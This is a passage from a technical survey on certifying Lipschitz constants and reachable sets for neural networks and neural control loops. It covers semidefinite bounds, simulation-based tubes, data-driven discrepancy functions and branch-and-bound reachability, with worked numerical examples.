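With a = 0.99 and c = 1, the square root rises from 1.4 at one step to 6.6 at a hundred. Hamelbeck and Schiffer did not compute this bound for their networks, but their certified bounds fell as length increased, then levelled off.

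### From slope limits to a matrix inequality

Their method, RNN-SDP, adapts one called LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, developed for feedforward networks. It starts from the fact that the slope of tanh or ReLU is always between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by Δv, its output changes by some Δh between 0 and Δv, so

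Δh(Δv − Δh) ≥ 0.

The layer product uses only the weaker fact that |Δh| ≤ |Δv|, which an activation that reverses the sign of a change could also satisfy.

Take a network with one hidden layer, so that Δv = W_0 Δx and Δy = W_1 Δh. Give each neuron i a weight λ_i ≥ 0, and suppose that

‖W_1 Δh‖² − L²‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ λ_i Δh_i(Δv_i − Δh_i) ≤ 0

for every Δx and Δh, including combinations that the network can't produce. For combinations that it can produce, the sum is at least zero, so the first two terms can't add up to more than zero. This means ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖, which is what we wanted to prove. The left-hand side is a quadratic form, and it is never positive exactly when its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Since this matrix depends linearly on L² and the λ_i, a semidefinite program can find the smallest L that any choice of weights certifies.

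This gives a tighter bound for the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Both of its weight matrices have norm √2, so the layer product is 2, and no rescaling of the neurons lowers it. With L = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the left-hand side above simplifies to −(Δh_1 + Δh_2 − Δx)², which is never positive. This certifies a constant of 1, the true value. The matrix inequality contains every entry of both weight matrices, so the bound reflects that the neurons respond to the same input and that the output subtracts one from the other. But the inequality doesn't contain the biases, so the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which has the same weight matrices, gets the same bound of 1 even though it is zero everywhere.

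LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer, where LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron. This makes the program faster to solve but the bound looser. For the network y_1 = ReLU(2x_1), y_2 = 2·ReLU(x_2), the true Lipschitz constant is 2 and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 4. LipSDP-Neuron gives 2 and LipSDP-Layer gives 2.5.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, which adds constraints between pairs of neurons but is not sound. Its pair constraint requires (Δh_1 − Δh_2)(Δv_1 − Δv_2) ≥ (Δh_1 − Δh_2)². In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), moving x from 0 to 1 changes both neurons' inputs by 1 but changes only the first neuron's output, so the constraint would require 0 ≥ 1. With this constraint, the program certifies constants arbitrarily close to zero for a function that rises from 0 to 1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained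 Networks* (2025) restates the theorem without the pair constraints, and RNN-SDP also omits them. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still refers readers to the 2019 lemma for the set of permitted weights.

### Certified bounds and searched values

RNN-SDP applies the matrix inequality to the unrolled network, with a separate weight for each neuron at each time step. To measure how tight the resulting bound is, Hamelbeck and Schiffer computed lower bounds on the true Lipschitz constant in two ways. For random sampling, they drew ten million input sequences, added Gaussian noise to each and kept the largest ratio of output change to input change. For active search, they adjusted both the sequence and its perturbation by gradient ascent to increase this ratio, starting from five random points and keeping the best result.

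At length 1, the certified bound was less than 1% above the value found by the active search. The gap then widened to roughly 30% and stayed there up to length 100. Both figures compare averages over the 100 networks. Since the search gives a lower bound on the true constant, the average slack is at most about 30%. Hamelbeck and Schiffer think the gap comes mostly from approximations that accumulate over the steps, not from the search missing worse cases, but they had no exact values to check this against.

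An excess of 1% compounding at every step would have reached a factor of 2.7 after a hundred steps. The gap levelled off because the effect of earlier inputs fades in these networks. The active search's values stopped changing at around the tenth step, and in the worst 100-step case it found, the two input sequences were identical until near the end. Bounding a hundred steps is therefore not much harder than bounding ten for these networks. A system that retains deviations for longer would be a harder test, and the 30% figure may not hold for it.

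Random sampling gave much lower sensitivity estimates than active search, and the gap widened as sequences got longer. One reason is that random noise spreads over all the steps, while only the last ten or so affect the final output. In a hundred-step sequence, those ten steps receive about a tenth of the perturbation's squared length. A typical sample therefore understates the sensitivity by a factor of about √10 ≈ 3 even if the noise within those steps points in the worst direction, which it almost never does. Measuring the certified bound against random sampling would have made the bound look increasingly loose for longer sequences, and relying on random sampling alone would have made the networks look safer than they are.

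CLEVER, a more sophisticated sampling method, fits an extreme-value distribution to sampled slopes and extrapolates to the maximum. According to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), its estimates are often tight but have no formal guarantee.

### The initial state and the input range

Gronwall's inequality has separate terms for the initial deviation and for later disturbances. RNN-SDP covers both with a single constant because it treats the initial hidden state as another input. Hamelbeck and Schiffer note that earlier methods for recurrent networks left this state out or assumed it was fixed. The initial state's effect fades within a few steps, but it explains why the constants were largest for short sequences. This effect matters most in model predictive control, where the controller restarts its predictions at every sampling instant and so never leaves the start-up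 phase.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer also tried to tighten the bound by limiting the inputs to the range from −1 to 1. They computed the range of values that could reach each neuron and used it to narrow the limits on that neuron's slope. The initial hidden state could still take any value that tanh can produce. Limiting the inputs lowered the certified constant by only 1.1% on average: 0.8% for sequences of up to 10 steps, 1.2% for 10 to 50 steps and 1.3% for longer ones. Tanh is steepest near zero, so the permitted range probably still included the most sensitive inputs. They concluded that the gain did not justify giving up a bound that holds for all inputs.

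Smaller regions can make a much bigger difference. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* tested a random 30-layer network with a layer product of 3 × 10^10. At the centre of the input region, the norm of the network's Jacobian was only 0.0015. As the region's radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125, the certified bounds of the two more accurate variants fell almost to this value.

### Estimators for deeper networks

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so estimators for large networks produce bounds with some slack. Semidefinite bounds have little slack, but they require a lot of computation as networks get deeper. The table gives results from *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* for random ReLU networks with 40 neurons per layer.

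| Method | Bound, 5 layers | Bound, 25 layers | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 24.3 | 24,404 | negligible |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 3.8 | 2.1 | 7 s, then 98 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 5.5 | 9.6 | 2 s, then 59 s |
| ECLipsE | 4.9 | 9.0 | grows linearly with depth |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 8.7 | 75 | near zero |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local-Acc, inputs within radius 1 | 4.6 | 1.3 | grows linearly with depth |

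The layer product is 6.4 times the LipSDP-Neuron bound at 5 layers and about 11,500 times the bound at 25. Both ratios correspond to a factor of about 1.45 per layer, so the ratio compounds steadily with depth.

ECLipsE replaces the single large program with a sequence of small ones, working through the network layer by layer and passing on a matrix that summarises the earlier layers. ECLipsE-Fast replaces each small program with a formula. An older method saves time by splitting the network into short pieces, bounding each piece with LipSDP and multiplying the bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues handled 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes this way, but multiplying the bounds reintroduces the layer product's slack at every cut.

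In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) ran current estimators on networks of up to 5,000 layers, using a laptop with 16 GB of memory. At 5,000 layers, ECLipsE took more than an hour, and only methods that use a formula for each layer finished. EP-LipSDP rewrites LipSDP as a problem that gradient-type algorithms can solve. It gave the tightest bounds up to 100 layers but ran out of memory at 5,000.

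Published comparisons give conflicting results for LipDiff, the algorithm that solves EP-LipSDP. In the 25-layer test above, LipDiff returned 24,095, barely below the layer product. In principle it has the same optimum as LipSDP, so it most likely stopped well short of it. Bin Hu, one of the researchers behind the favourable results, also helped develop the method.

### Networks with built-in limits

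The alternative is to fix the constant before training. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of work on networks whose layers all have Lipschitz constant 1, and sort the methods into three families:

- Regularisation adds a penalty that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one. In practice the matrices only come close, so the limit is not strict.
- Parameterisation trains a free matrix θ and computes the weights from it by a formula that always gives norm at most 1. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal.
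- Manifold optimisation changes the training algorithm so that every update takes one orthogonal matrix to another.

These designs make the layer product useful again. An orthogonal matrix stretches every direction by the same factor, so successive matrices can't be misaligned, and the remaining slack comes from the activations. The bound is known in advance, so certifying a prediction requires running the network only once. A classifier's predicted class can't change if the perturbation is smaller than the margin between the two highest scores divided by √2·L.

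On one digit classifier, local bounds increased the average certified radius 6.14-fold over the layer product. But Brau and colleagues argue that a better estimate after ordinary training isn't enough, because nothing in the training made the margins large. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can also have tiny margins, so it needs a loss function that rewards large ones. The approach also excludes standard transformers, since their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

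A controller has no class margin, and too low a limit on its Lipschitz constant can make its task impossible. In the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, the distance between two states grows by a factor of 1.5 per step without control. A controller with Lipschitz constant 0.4 can lower that factor to 1.1 at best, so the states still move apart. Making trajectories converge requires a constant above 0.5.

### From the network to the loop

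A tight Lipschitz constant for the network can still give a loose bound for the control loop. Wang and colleagues showed this in a simulation of one spacecraft docking with another. A linear controller steers the craft, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction, and the strength of each thruster can vary by 5%. They bounded the loop's gain, which limits the total difference over time between the states of two runs, relative to the total difference in their thrust disturbances.

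Putting the plant's equations and the constraints on every neuron into one matrix inequality gave a gain bound of 1.15. Replacing the network with its Lipschitz constant gave 1.79, even with the tightest estimator. The second bound has to hold for every function with the same constant, including one that pushes the craft the wrong way. In synthetic tests, however, solving the full inequality ran out of memory at 80 layers. A smaller inequality, developed to address this, summarises most of the network but keeps a term linking its input to its output, and it gave a bound of 1.23.

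For the docking problem, keeping this link mattered more than estimating the network's Lipschitz constant well. The new method gave a bound of 1.48 even with the loosest estimator, better than the 1.79 from the tightest constant alone. For a synthetic plant with one state and a 20-layer network, the tightest constant alone did better, with a bound of 7.40 compared with 8.60 for the new method with the loosest estimator.

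A Lipschitz constant also doesn't show where trajectories end up. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the network always outputs the same number b, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. The state is multiplied alternately by 0.6 and 0.7, and b is added at every step. All trajectories approach each other, but they end up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93 if b = 1, and between about 27.6 and 29.3 if b = 10. If the unsafe set begins at 20, the loop with b = 1 can be safe but the loop with b = 10 can't, even though the two loops have the same Lipschitz constants.

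## Reachable tubes built around simulated trajectories

Widening a simulated trajectory by a bound on how far nearby trajectories can separate from it gives a tube that contains every run from a ball of initial states. The simulation also shows which part of the state space these runs pass through, which a Lipschitz constant alone does not. The separation there may grow far more slowly than the worst rate anywhere in the state space.

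A separation bound of this kind is called a discrepancy function. It is a function β(x, x′, t) that is never smaller than the distance at time t between the trajectories from x and x′, and that goes to zero as x′ approaches x. The first property makes the tube sound, and the second means that smaller balls give thinner tubes. *Proving Abstractions of Dynamical Systems through Numerical Simulations* (Mitra, 2014) lists Lipschitz constants, contraction metrics and incremental Lyapunov functions as sources of discrepancy functions "of varying quality", and leaves the user to supply one. Fan and Mitra removed that requirement with ComputeLDF, an algorithm that computes a local discrepancy function from the simulation.

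The verifier covers the initial set with balls. If a whole segment of a tube lies inside the unsafe set, the system is unsafe. If a tube only partly overlaps the unsafe set, the verifier splits its ball into balls of half the radius and tries again. It always terminates if the system is unsafe, or if a positive gap separates the reachable set from the unsafe set.

### How ComputeLDF works

The simulation comes as a sequence of small sets R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, each of diameter at most ε and each containing the exact trajectory at its sampling time. Let Δ be the current radius of the tube and τ the length of the next time step. ComputeLDF then does the following:

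1. It takes the convex hull of the sets at the two ends of the step and widens it by (Δ + ε)e^(Lτ). Call the result S.
2. It evaluates the Jacobian at the centre of S and finds λ, the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part. This is the matrix measure at that point.
3. It bounds how much the symmetric part can change within S, in norm, and adds this correction to λ. The sum is the growth rate b.
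4. It sets the new radius to (Δ + ε)e^(bτ) and moves on to the next step.

The Lipschitz constant L appears only in the first of these, and the exponential growth it causes lasts for a single step, because the next step starts from the new Δ rather than the radius of S. Overestimating L makes S, and therefore the correction, somewhat too large. Shortening the step reduces this effect.

The result is still a proof because every step relies on an inequality that holds for all states in the tube. By Gronwall's inequality, no trajectory leaves S during the step. Since S is convex, the mean-value formula applies, and the distance between any two of these trajectories grows at an exponential rate no greater than the largest matrix measure in S. Adding a symmetric matrix E to another symmetric matrix moves each eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖, so b is at least that largest measure. The ball of radius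 Δ at the end of the step therefore contains every trajectory, and the argument can be repeated from that ball. Computing the largest measure requires a region to compute it over, which the coarse enclosure provides.

The equation x′ = −x³, simulated from x = 1 with an initial ball of radius 0.1, shows how much the bounds can differ. For |x| up to 1.2, the slope −3x² is at most 4.32 in magnitude, so L = 4.32. With τ = 0.01 and an exact simulation, S runs from 0.886 to 1.104. The slope at its centre is −2.97 and the correction is 0.69, so b = −2.28 and the computed radius shrinks to 0.0977 after one step. The true radius is then 0.0974, while Gronwall's inequality gives 0.1044. By t = 1 the true radius is 0.0213. ComputeLDF with very short steps gives 0.0243, which is 14% too large, and Gronwall's inequality gives 7.5, about 350 times too large.

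Negative rates also occur in practical models. *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) reports a rate of −1.05 from the same algorithm for a circuit with a fixed input signal, so the tube loses about 65% of its width per unit of time.

Fan and Mitra extend the algorithm to inputs that vary from run to run, but their extension loosens the bound more than necessary. The growth rate becomes the matrix measure plus ½, because they use the inequality 2pq ≤ p² + q² to separate the deviation from the disturbance. A loop with a measure of −0.3 therefore gets a tube that grows at a rate of 0.2. Kapela and Zgliczynski's disturbance bound keeps the measure unchanged, so their bound levels off for the same loop.

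### What the experiments compared

The matrix measure depends on the choice of coordinates, as the oscillator solved by hand showed, so Fan and Mitra also wrote a version that changes coordinates along the way. It takes an average Jacobian over a block of time steps, finds coordinates in which that matrix is close to diagonal, and computes the rates in those coordinates. Each block multiplies the radius by the condition number of the coordinate change, so using fewer, longer blocks reduces the growth from this factor. Their printed pseudocode applies the factor only at the end of a block, but the proof needs it at the start, since otherwise the enclosures inside the block can be too small.

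They ran both versions on standard nonlinear benchmarks with a 10-second time horizon and a 30-minute limit on computing time. They placed most of the unsafe sets close to the tubes to force many refinements. The table also gives running times for Flow*, a tool that propagates a whole set of states using polynomial approximations.

| System | State variables | Simulations, with coordinate changes | Simulations, without | Time, with | Time, Flow* |
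|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 9 | 61 | 0.4 s | 11 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 5 | 61 | 0.4 s | 9 s |
| Lorenz attractor | 3 | 570 | 3,105 | 14 s | 53 s |
| Robot arm | 4 | 81 | 1,159 | 4.7 s | 169 s |
| Two coupled Van der Pol oscillators | 4 | 41 | 1,353 | 2.2 s | 93 s |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 7 | 321 | timed out | 21 s | timed out |
| Helicopter (linear model) | 28 | 585 | timed out | 68 s | timed out |

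Both columns of simulation counts use local matrix measures. Fan and Mitra did not run the global Gronwall bound, so the comparison shows how much good coordinates help, but not how much local rates improve on a Lipschitz constant. The difference in tube width is also smaller than the counts suggest. If the number of balls scales with the fourth power of 1/radius, the robot arm's drop from 1,159 simulations to 81 corresponds to balls with only about twice the radius.

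Flow* needs only the differential equations, whereas Fan and Mitra's program also needs the Jacobian, a Lipschitz constant and a routine that maximises each entry of the correction, so the comparison favours ComputeLDF in this respect. Their program used Matlab's ordinary solver and took its error tolerance as ε. The algorithm is sound, but these results assume that the solver's error stayed within that tolerance. A validated solver, which returns proven enclosures, would remove the assumption.

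Refinement can reduce conservatism, but it takes more computing time. For the robot arm with an initial set of diameter 0.2, the verifier needed 5 simulations to prove that the arm's angle never exceeds 3, and 161, about 32 times as many, to prove that it never exceeds 2.15. With the limit at 2.14, it found a real violation after 45 simulations. Even with a loose bound, refinement therefore proved a limit within 0.01 of the arm's maximum angle.

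### Sensitivity matrices without a remainder

A more direct method computes the state-transition matrix Φ along the simulation. Standard solvers can integrate its equation together with the trajectory. In *Systematic Simulation Using Sensitivity Analysis*, Donzé and Maler (2007) call Φ the sensitivity matrix and estimate the tube's radius at time t as ‖Φ(t, 0)‖ times the initial radius r. This estimate is exact for linear systems, including those whose matrix changes with time. In a test with 50 state variables, two of them uncertain, one simulation was enough to prove safety.

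For nonlinear systems, Donzé and Maler prove that the error of the estimate is at most M·r² for some constant M. They do not compute M, and the estimate can be too large or too small. In the example x′ = −x³ with an initial radius of 0.1, the estimate at t = 1 is 0.0192 and the true radius is 0.0213, so a tube of the estimated width would miss some of the trajectories it is meant to contain. Reducing the initial radius to 0.01 cuts the shortfall from 10% to 1%, as the quadratic error term predicts.

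The estimate has an advantage over longer horizons. ComputeLDF computes each radius from the previous one, so any excess carries over into the next step. The sensitivity matrix tracks direction, so a deviation that grows and then shrinks leaves no excess. Donzé and Maler used the estimate on two oscillator circuits, one of which barely contracts, to argue that trajectories return to the set they started from. They sampled the initial set with r = 0.001 and treated r² as negligible. They state that this is not yet a formal proof because M is unknown.

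### Learning the growth rate from data

Both methods need equations for the plant. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, dropped this requirement for car models that exist only as simulation programs. Their tool, DryVR, assumes that two trajectories with initial distance d are never more than K·e^(γt)·d apart. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight-line condition:

ln(distance at t / initial distance) ≤ γt + ln K.

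Every pair of simulations gives a point for each sampled time. DryVR uses a linear program to find the line that lies above all the points and is as low as possible at the end of the horizon. It can also fit a separate rate for each time interval.

The guarantee is statistical. For a failure rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ, the stated requirement is (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) independent samples, or 461 for a 1% failure rate at 99% confidence. The short proof treats the line as if it were fixed before the sampling, so the real requirement is somewhat higher. Fan and colleagues used far fewer traces. With more than 20, the learned bound held at over 99.9% of the points in a test on 1,000 fresh traces. The test is good evidence for the bound, but the theorem guarantees much less with so few traces. Twenty traces contain only ten pairs with no trace in common, and with ten independent samples the formula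 gives a failure rate limit of 46% at 99% confidence.

Even with a failure rate of 0.1%, the tube may be too thin for some initial states, and a dangerous trajectory could start from one of them. The soundness theorem for DryVR therefore assumes that the learned discrepancy function is correct, and under that assumption a verdict of "safe" is correct.

*Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) applies the tool to emergency braking. Two cars travel at 30 metres per second, 40 to 50 metres apart, and the driver behind takes between 0.7 and 2.4 seconds to react. The paper divides the ranges of gap and reaction time into 170 cells, and for each cell the tool either ruled out a collision or bounded the impact speed. For a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the bound was 17.5 metres per second. The analysis needed only a simulation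 program as its vehicle model, and ComputeLDF could not have used such a model.

### Linearisation with a bounded remainder

Bounding the terms that the sensitivity estimate leaves out turns it into a proof. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, do this for tubes with flat faces. Each face is defined by a condition aᵀ(x − c(t)) ≤ y, where c(t) is the simulated trajectory, a is normal to the face and y is the face's distance from c(t), up to scaling. They let a change according to a′ = −A(t)ᵀa, where A(t) is the Jacobian along c(t). This cancels the linear part of the motion, so y only has to grow fast enough to cover the remainder at every point of the face.

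For a linear system, y never changes and the tube is exact. This method improves on ComputeLDF because its faces turn with the flow, while ComputeLDF bounds the growth of every deviation by the worst rate in any direction, however the flow turns it.

ComputeLDF bounds the separation of any two trajectories in the tube, but a tube only needs a bound on each trajectory's distance from the simulated one. In *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) therefore move from the known state to the unknown one along one coordinate at a time, instead of in a straight line. Take the function x₁x₂ on the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, with the known state at the origin. The usual method lets both partial derivatives range from −1 to 1. On the new path, x₁ moves while x₂ is still zero, so the partial derivative with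 respect to x₁ is exactly 0 and only the one with respect to x₂ varies. When intervals bound the Jacobian's entries, this method never gives a looser growth rate than the usual one.

### Neural models at control speed

*GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the linearisation remainder in planning problems that a robot must solve while it moves. The solver chooses a nominal trajectory and a linear feedback law together, and surrounds the trajectory with a tube that must satisfy all the constraints. Some of the plants have explicit equations, and one is modelled by a neural network trained to predict the next state. This network is not the controller, but a neural controller raises the same problem of bounding a network's departure from its linearisation.

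For explicit equations, the linearisation remainder depends on second derivatives, which Fang and colleagues bound along a coordinate-by-coordinate path. For the network, they use CROWN, a verification method that bounds a network's output over a box from above and below by affine functions (linear functions plus constants). Subtracting the linearisation from both gives affine bounds on the remainder. An affine function on a box takes its extreme values at corners, so the final bound requires almost no computation.

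The remainder bound and the tube's width depend on each other, so the solver updates them in turn. Fang and colleagues prove that any solution satisfying all the constraints contains every possible trajectory of the model. The solver stops at a tolerance or an iteration limit, so the proof applies only if the final iterate satisfies the constraints.

The effect of the remainder depends on the system. For a satellite with seven state variables, including it widened the tubes by 4%, and the tubes were 20% narrower than those from a global bound on curvature. For the neural model of a robot pushing a T-shaped block, including the remainder made the tubes 99% wider, but it kept all the simulated runs inside the tube, whereas some had left without it. These percentages compare tubes with each other and are not tightness ratios, because the true reachable sets are unknown.

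For a six-variable drone model, the tube built around simulated trajectories covered 91% less area than a tube computed from a contraction metric, which has to hold over the whole state space. A general interval-based reachability tool did even worse, with its tube diverging after a few steps.

Computing the remainder bounds took 0.36 milliseconds for the satellite and 0.94 milliseconds for a 12-variable drone. CORA, an established reachability toolbox, took 12 and 227 seconds to compute its version of the bounds. Most of the speed-up comes from the parallel implementation rather than the new bound, since the classical bound took 0.22 and 0.45 milliseconds in the same software. One iteration of the whole solver took 15 milliseconds for the satellite and 762 milliseconds for the neural model, which is within that model's one-second time step. The guarantee covers the network as trained, so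 the tube does not account for any difference between the network's prediction and the real block's motion.

### When local rates stop helping

A wider tube covers more of the state space, which raises the rate b and widens the tube further. In the example x′ = −x³, this feedback produces a threshold in the initial radius. With a simulation from x = 1 and very short steps, ComputeLDF's tube shrinks to zero if the initial radius is 0.28, but grows without limit at about t = 8.3 if it is 0.30, even though every true trajectory converges to zero. This happens because the correction term is a norm, so any change in the slope raises the rate, even where the slope becomes more negative. Using the exact maximum of the matrix measure would keep the rate at or below zero here.

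The aircraft model behaved similarly. Fan and Mitra needed one simulation for an initial set of diameter 20, 257 for a diameter of 40, 6,465 for 46 and 24,001 for 50. In seven dimensions, increasing the diameter from 20 to 50 multiplies the volume by about 610, so the number of simulations grew far faster than the volume. Part of the increase is because trajectories from a larger initial set also come closer to the fixed unsafe set.

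Extending the aircraft's horizon from 10 to 100 seconds left the number of simulations at 321, and the running time grew in proportion to the horizon, so a long horizon is not a problem by itself. But if the rate is too high by a constant amount, the excess compounds over time. An excess of 0.1 per second makes the tube 22,000 times too wide after 100 seconds.

In the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, neighbouring trajectories do separate exponentially. Fan and Mitra used an initial set of diameter only 0.02 and defined the unsafe set as x > 10,000. With the usual parameters, x stays within about 20 of zero, so the unsafe set was hundreds of times further from zero than any state the system visits. The verifier still needed 570 simulations, even with coordinate changes.

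For an unstable trajectory, a tighter bound may not help. In the system x′ = x, deviations grow by a factor of 22,026 in 10 seconds, and the matrix measure gives this factor exactly. If the trajectories pass within 1 unit of the unsafe set, each simulation can certify an initial interval of total width 0.00009, so covering a range of width 1 takes about 11,000 simulations. With four such variables, it takes about 10^16. Because the tightness ratio is already 1, only a smaller initial set, a shorter horizon or a controller that stops the growth can reduce the number of simulations.

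## Reachable sets of neural control loops

A tube widens a single simulated trajectory, whereas the tools below start from the whole initial set, usually a box. For each time step, they compute a set that contains every state the loop can occupy. This set can be larger than necessary because the tool bounds the network's output too loosely over the current set, a step that uses Lipschitz constants. Even if every bound on the network is exact, the set can still be too large because the tool stores it as a simple shape that includes states no trajectory reaches.

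### The wrapping effect

Consider a loop that rotates the state by 45° around the origin at every step, and let the initial set be the axis-aligned square of half-width 1 centered at the origin. After one step, the true set is the same square rotated by 45°. The smallest axis-aligned box around it has half-width √2 and twice the area, and its corners contain no reachable state. A tool that stores only this box rotates all of it in the next step, including the empty corners, then puts a new box around the result. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box has half-width (√2)^8 = 16 and 256 times the true area. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

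Each of the eight boxes is the smallest one that fits around the image of the box before it, so better one-step bounds can't help. Shorter time steps make the final box larger. With turns of 1°, a full revolution takes 360 steps, each of which widens the box by 1.7%, and the final half-width is about 480. As the steps get shorter, the final half-width tends to e^(2π) ≈ 535. The matrix measure also gives a factor of e^(2π) for a full revolution if the norm is the largest absolute entry.

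The boxes stop growing only if each step also shrinks the state to 71% of its size or less. If each step shrinks it to 80%, the true half-width after eight steps is 0.17, but the box's half-width has grown to 2.7.

In this example, a box that rotates with the flow avoids the effect. Computing the eight-step map first and enclosing its output once also avoids it, because eight turns of 45° return every state to its starting point. Most of the methods below use some version of these two remedies.

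### Directional constants and splitting

*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) uses Lipschitz constants to enclose the set of possible next states of a loop with a linear plant, x⁺ = F(x) = Ax + Bπ(x). It bounds this set one direction at a time. For a unit vector c, c·F(x) is the position of the next state along c, and its Lipschitz constant L_c limits how fast that position can change with x. An extension of LipSDP gives an upper bound on L_c from a single matrix inequality that contains A, B and the network's weights, so the bound can account for cancellation between the plant and the controller, which is lost when the two are bounded separately.

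No point of a box with centre m and diameter d lies further than d/2 from the centre, so everywhere in the box

c·F(x) ≥ c·F(m) − L_c·d/2.

Using −c instead of c gives an upper bound. Each pair of bounds confines the next set to a slab, and the intersection of several slabs is a polyhedron.

Bounding each direction separately gives tighter bounds for the stable two-state loop solved earlier, with x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂. The initial set is the square of half-width 1, whose corners are √2 from the centre. After one step, the single constant 1.207 gives a half-width of 1.71 in both variables. The directional constants, 1.118 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, give half-widths of 1.58 and 0.71. The true values are 1.5 and 0.5. Cutting the square into four smaller squares and bounding each one halves the remaining excess, and each further round of cuts halves it again.

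ReachLipBnB automates this cutting with branch and bound, a standard method of global optimisation. To find the minimum of c·F(x), it evaluates the loop at the centre of each box, which gives a value that the loop attains. It discards any box whose lower bound exceeds the best value found so far, and it cuts the boxes with the lowest bounds in half along their longest side. It stops when the gap between the best value and the lowest bound falls below a tolerance ε. It can keep the same Lipschitz constant after each cut, because a constant that holds on a box also holds on every part of it.

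A loose Lipschitz constant slows the computation but does not loosen the final bound. The gap on a box is at most ε once the box's diameter is below 2ε/L_c, so if L_c doubles, the boxes must be half as wide to guarantee the same gap. Entesari and colleagues tested this by training a second network with a lower Lipschitz constant. At a tolerance of 0.001, the number of branches fell from 8,800 to 2,900 and the run time from 1.52 to 1.23 seconds.

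Those figures are for five steps of a double integrator, a plant whose two states are the position and velocity of a mass on a line. At a tolerance of 0.1, the original network took 0.99 seconds. The hundredfold finer tolerance needed eight times as many branches but only about 50% more time, so most of the time was probably spent on the 20 semidefinite programs that supply the constants. Two earlier tools, ReachLP and ReachSDP, took 0.89 and 2.01 seconds. Entesari and colleagues plot the sets from all three tools but give no areas, so only the tools' speeds can be compared numerically.

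The tolerance applies to a single step with the previous box fixed, so cutting doesn't reduce wrapping. To reduce wrapping, ReachLipBnB simulates some trajectories and chooses the orientation of each box by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points spreads most. The simulations don't affect soundness, because a box with any orientation is valid if the bounds on its sides are valid. A poor orientation only makes the box larger.

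The largest example was a quadrotor model with six state variables, controlled by a network with 64 hidden neurons. The analysis covered 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, from an initial set in which each velocity was known to within 0.0001. Cutting the input set into boxes works best when there are few state variables, since the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

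### Networks with an easily computed constant

Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, avoid the NP-hard problem of finding a general network's exact Lipschitz constant by using two-level lattice networks, which output the maximum of several minimums of linear functions. The Lipschitz constant of such a network is at most the steepness of its steepest linear function, and equals it if every linear function appears somewhere in the graph. For example, max(min(x, 2), −3x) has pieces with slopes 1, 0 and −3, so its constant is 3. Lattice networks can represent every function that ordinary ReLU networks can.

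With this constant, the current set can be covered with cubes small enough that the computed box around the next set is within any chosen tolerance of the smallest possible box. Ferlez and Shoukry prove that, for a fixed number of states, this takes time polynomial in the constant. They compared their tool L-TLLBox, which builds on the same idea, with NNV, an established toolbox for verifying neural networks and the loops they control. On the problems that both tools completed, L-TLLBox was between 32 and 5,392 times faster, and its final boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's.

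This result suggests that methods involving Lipschitz constants aren't always loose, but it is weak evidence that Lipschitz bounds themselves are tight. L-TLLBox uses a separate routine, FastBATLLNN, to bound the network's output on each cube directly instead of bounding it with the Lipschitz constant. It cuts the cube further only if the output range is too wide. The constant sets the interval that FastBATLLNN has to search and appears in the worst-case run time. Ferlez and Shoukry explain the advantage of direct bounds with a controller shaped like a fine sawtooth, which has a large Lipschitz constant because its slopes are steep, even though its output barely changes.

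The test was also small, with 40 two-input, one-output networks paired with randomly generated plants and run over three time steps. L-TLLBox finished all 40 problems. NNV finished 11 within the limit of four days each, so the area comparison rests on those 11 cases. Ten of them involved the smallest networks. On the eleventh, L-TLLBox took 25 seconds and NNV took 139,000 seconds, or nearly 39 hours. L-TLLBox passes a box from each step to the next, which makes it subject to the wrapping effect, but three steps give that effect little time to build up.

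### Linear bounds in place of constants

Linear bound propagation, the technique behind CROWN, keeps the information about direction that a Lipschitz constant discards. It encloses the output between two linear functions of the input, plus constants. The ReLU is the only nonlinear part of many networks. If its input a lies between p < 0 and q > 0, then

αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ q(a − p)/(q − p)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through its kink.

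A one-state loop shows how much direction can matter. The plant is x⁺ = x + u and the controller is u = −ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. The next state is x if x is negative and 0 otherwise, so it lies between −1 and 0.

- With separate Lipschitz constants, the plant contributes 1 and the controller contributes 1. The next state can then be up to 2 away from its value at the centre, which gives the range −2 to 2.
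- Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each quantity. It subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from a number between −1 and 1 and gets −2 to 1.
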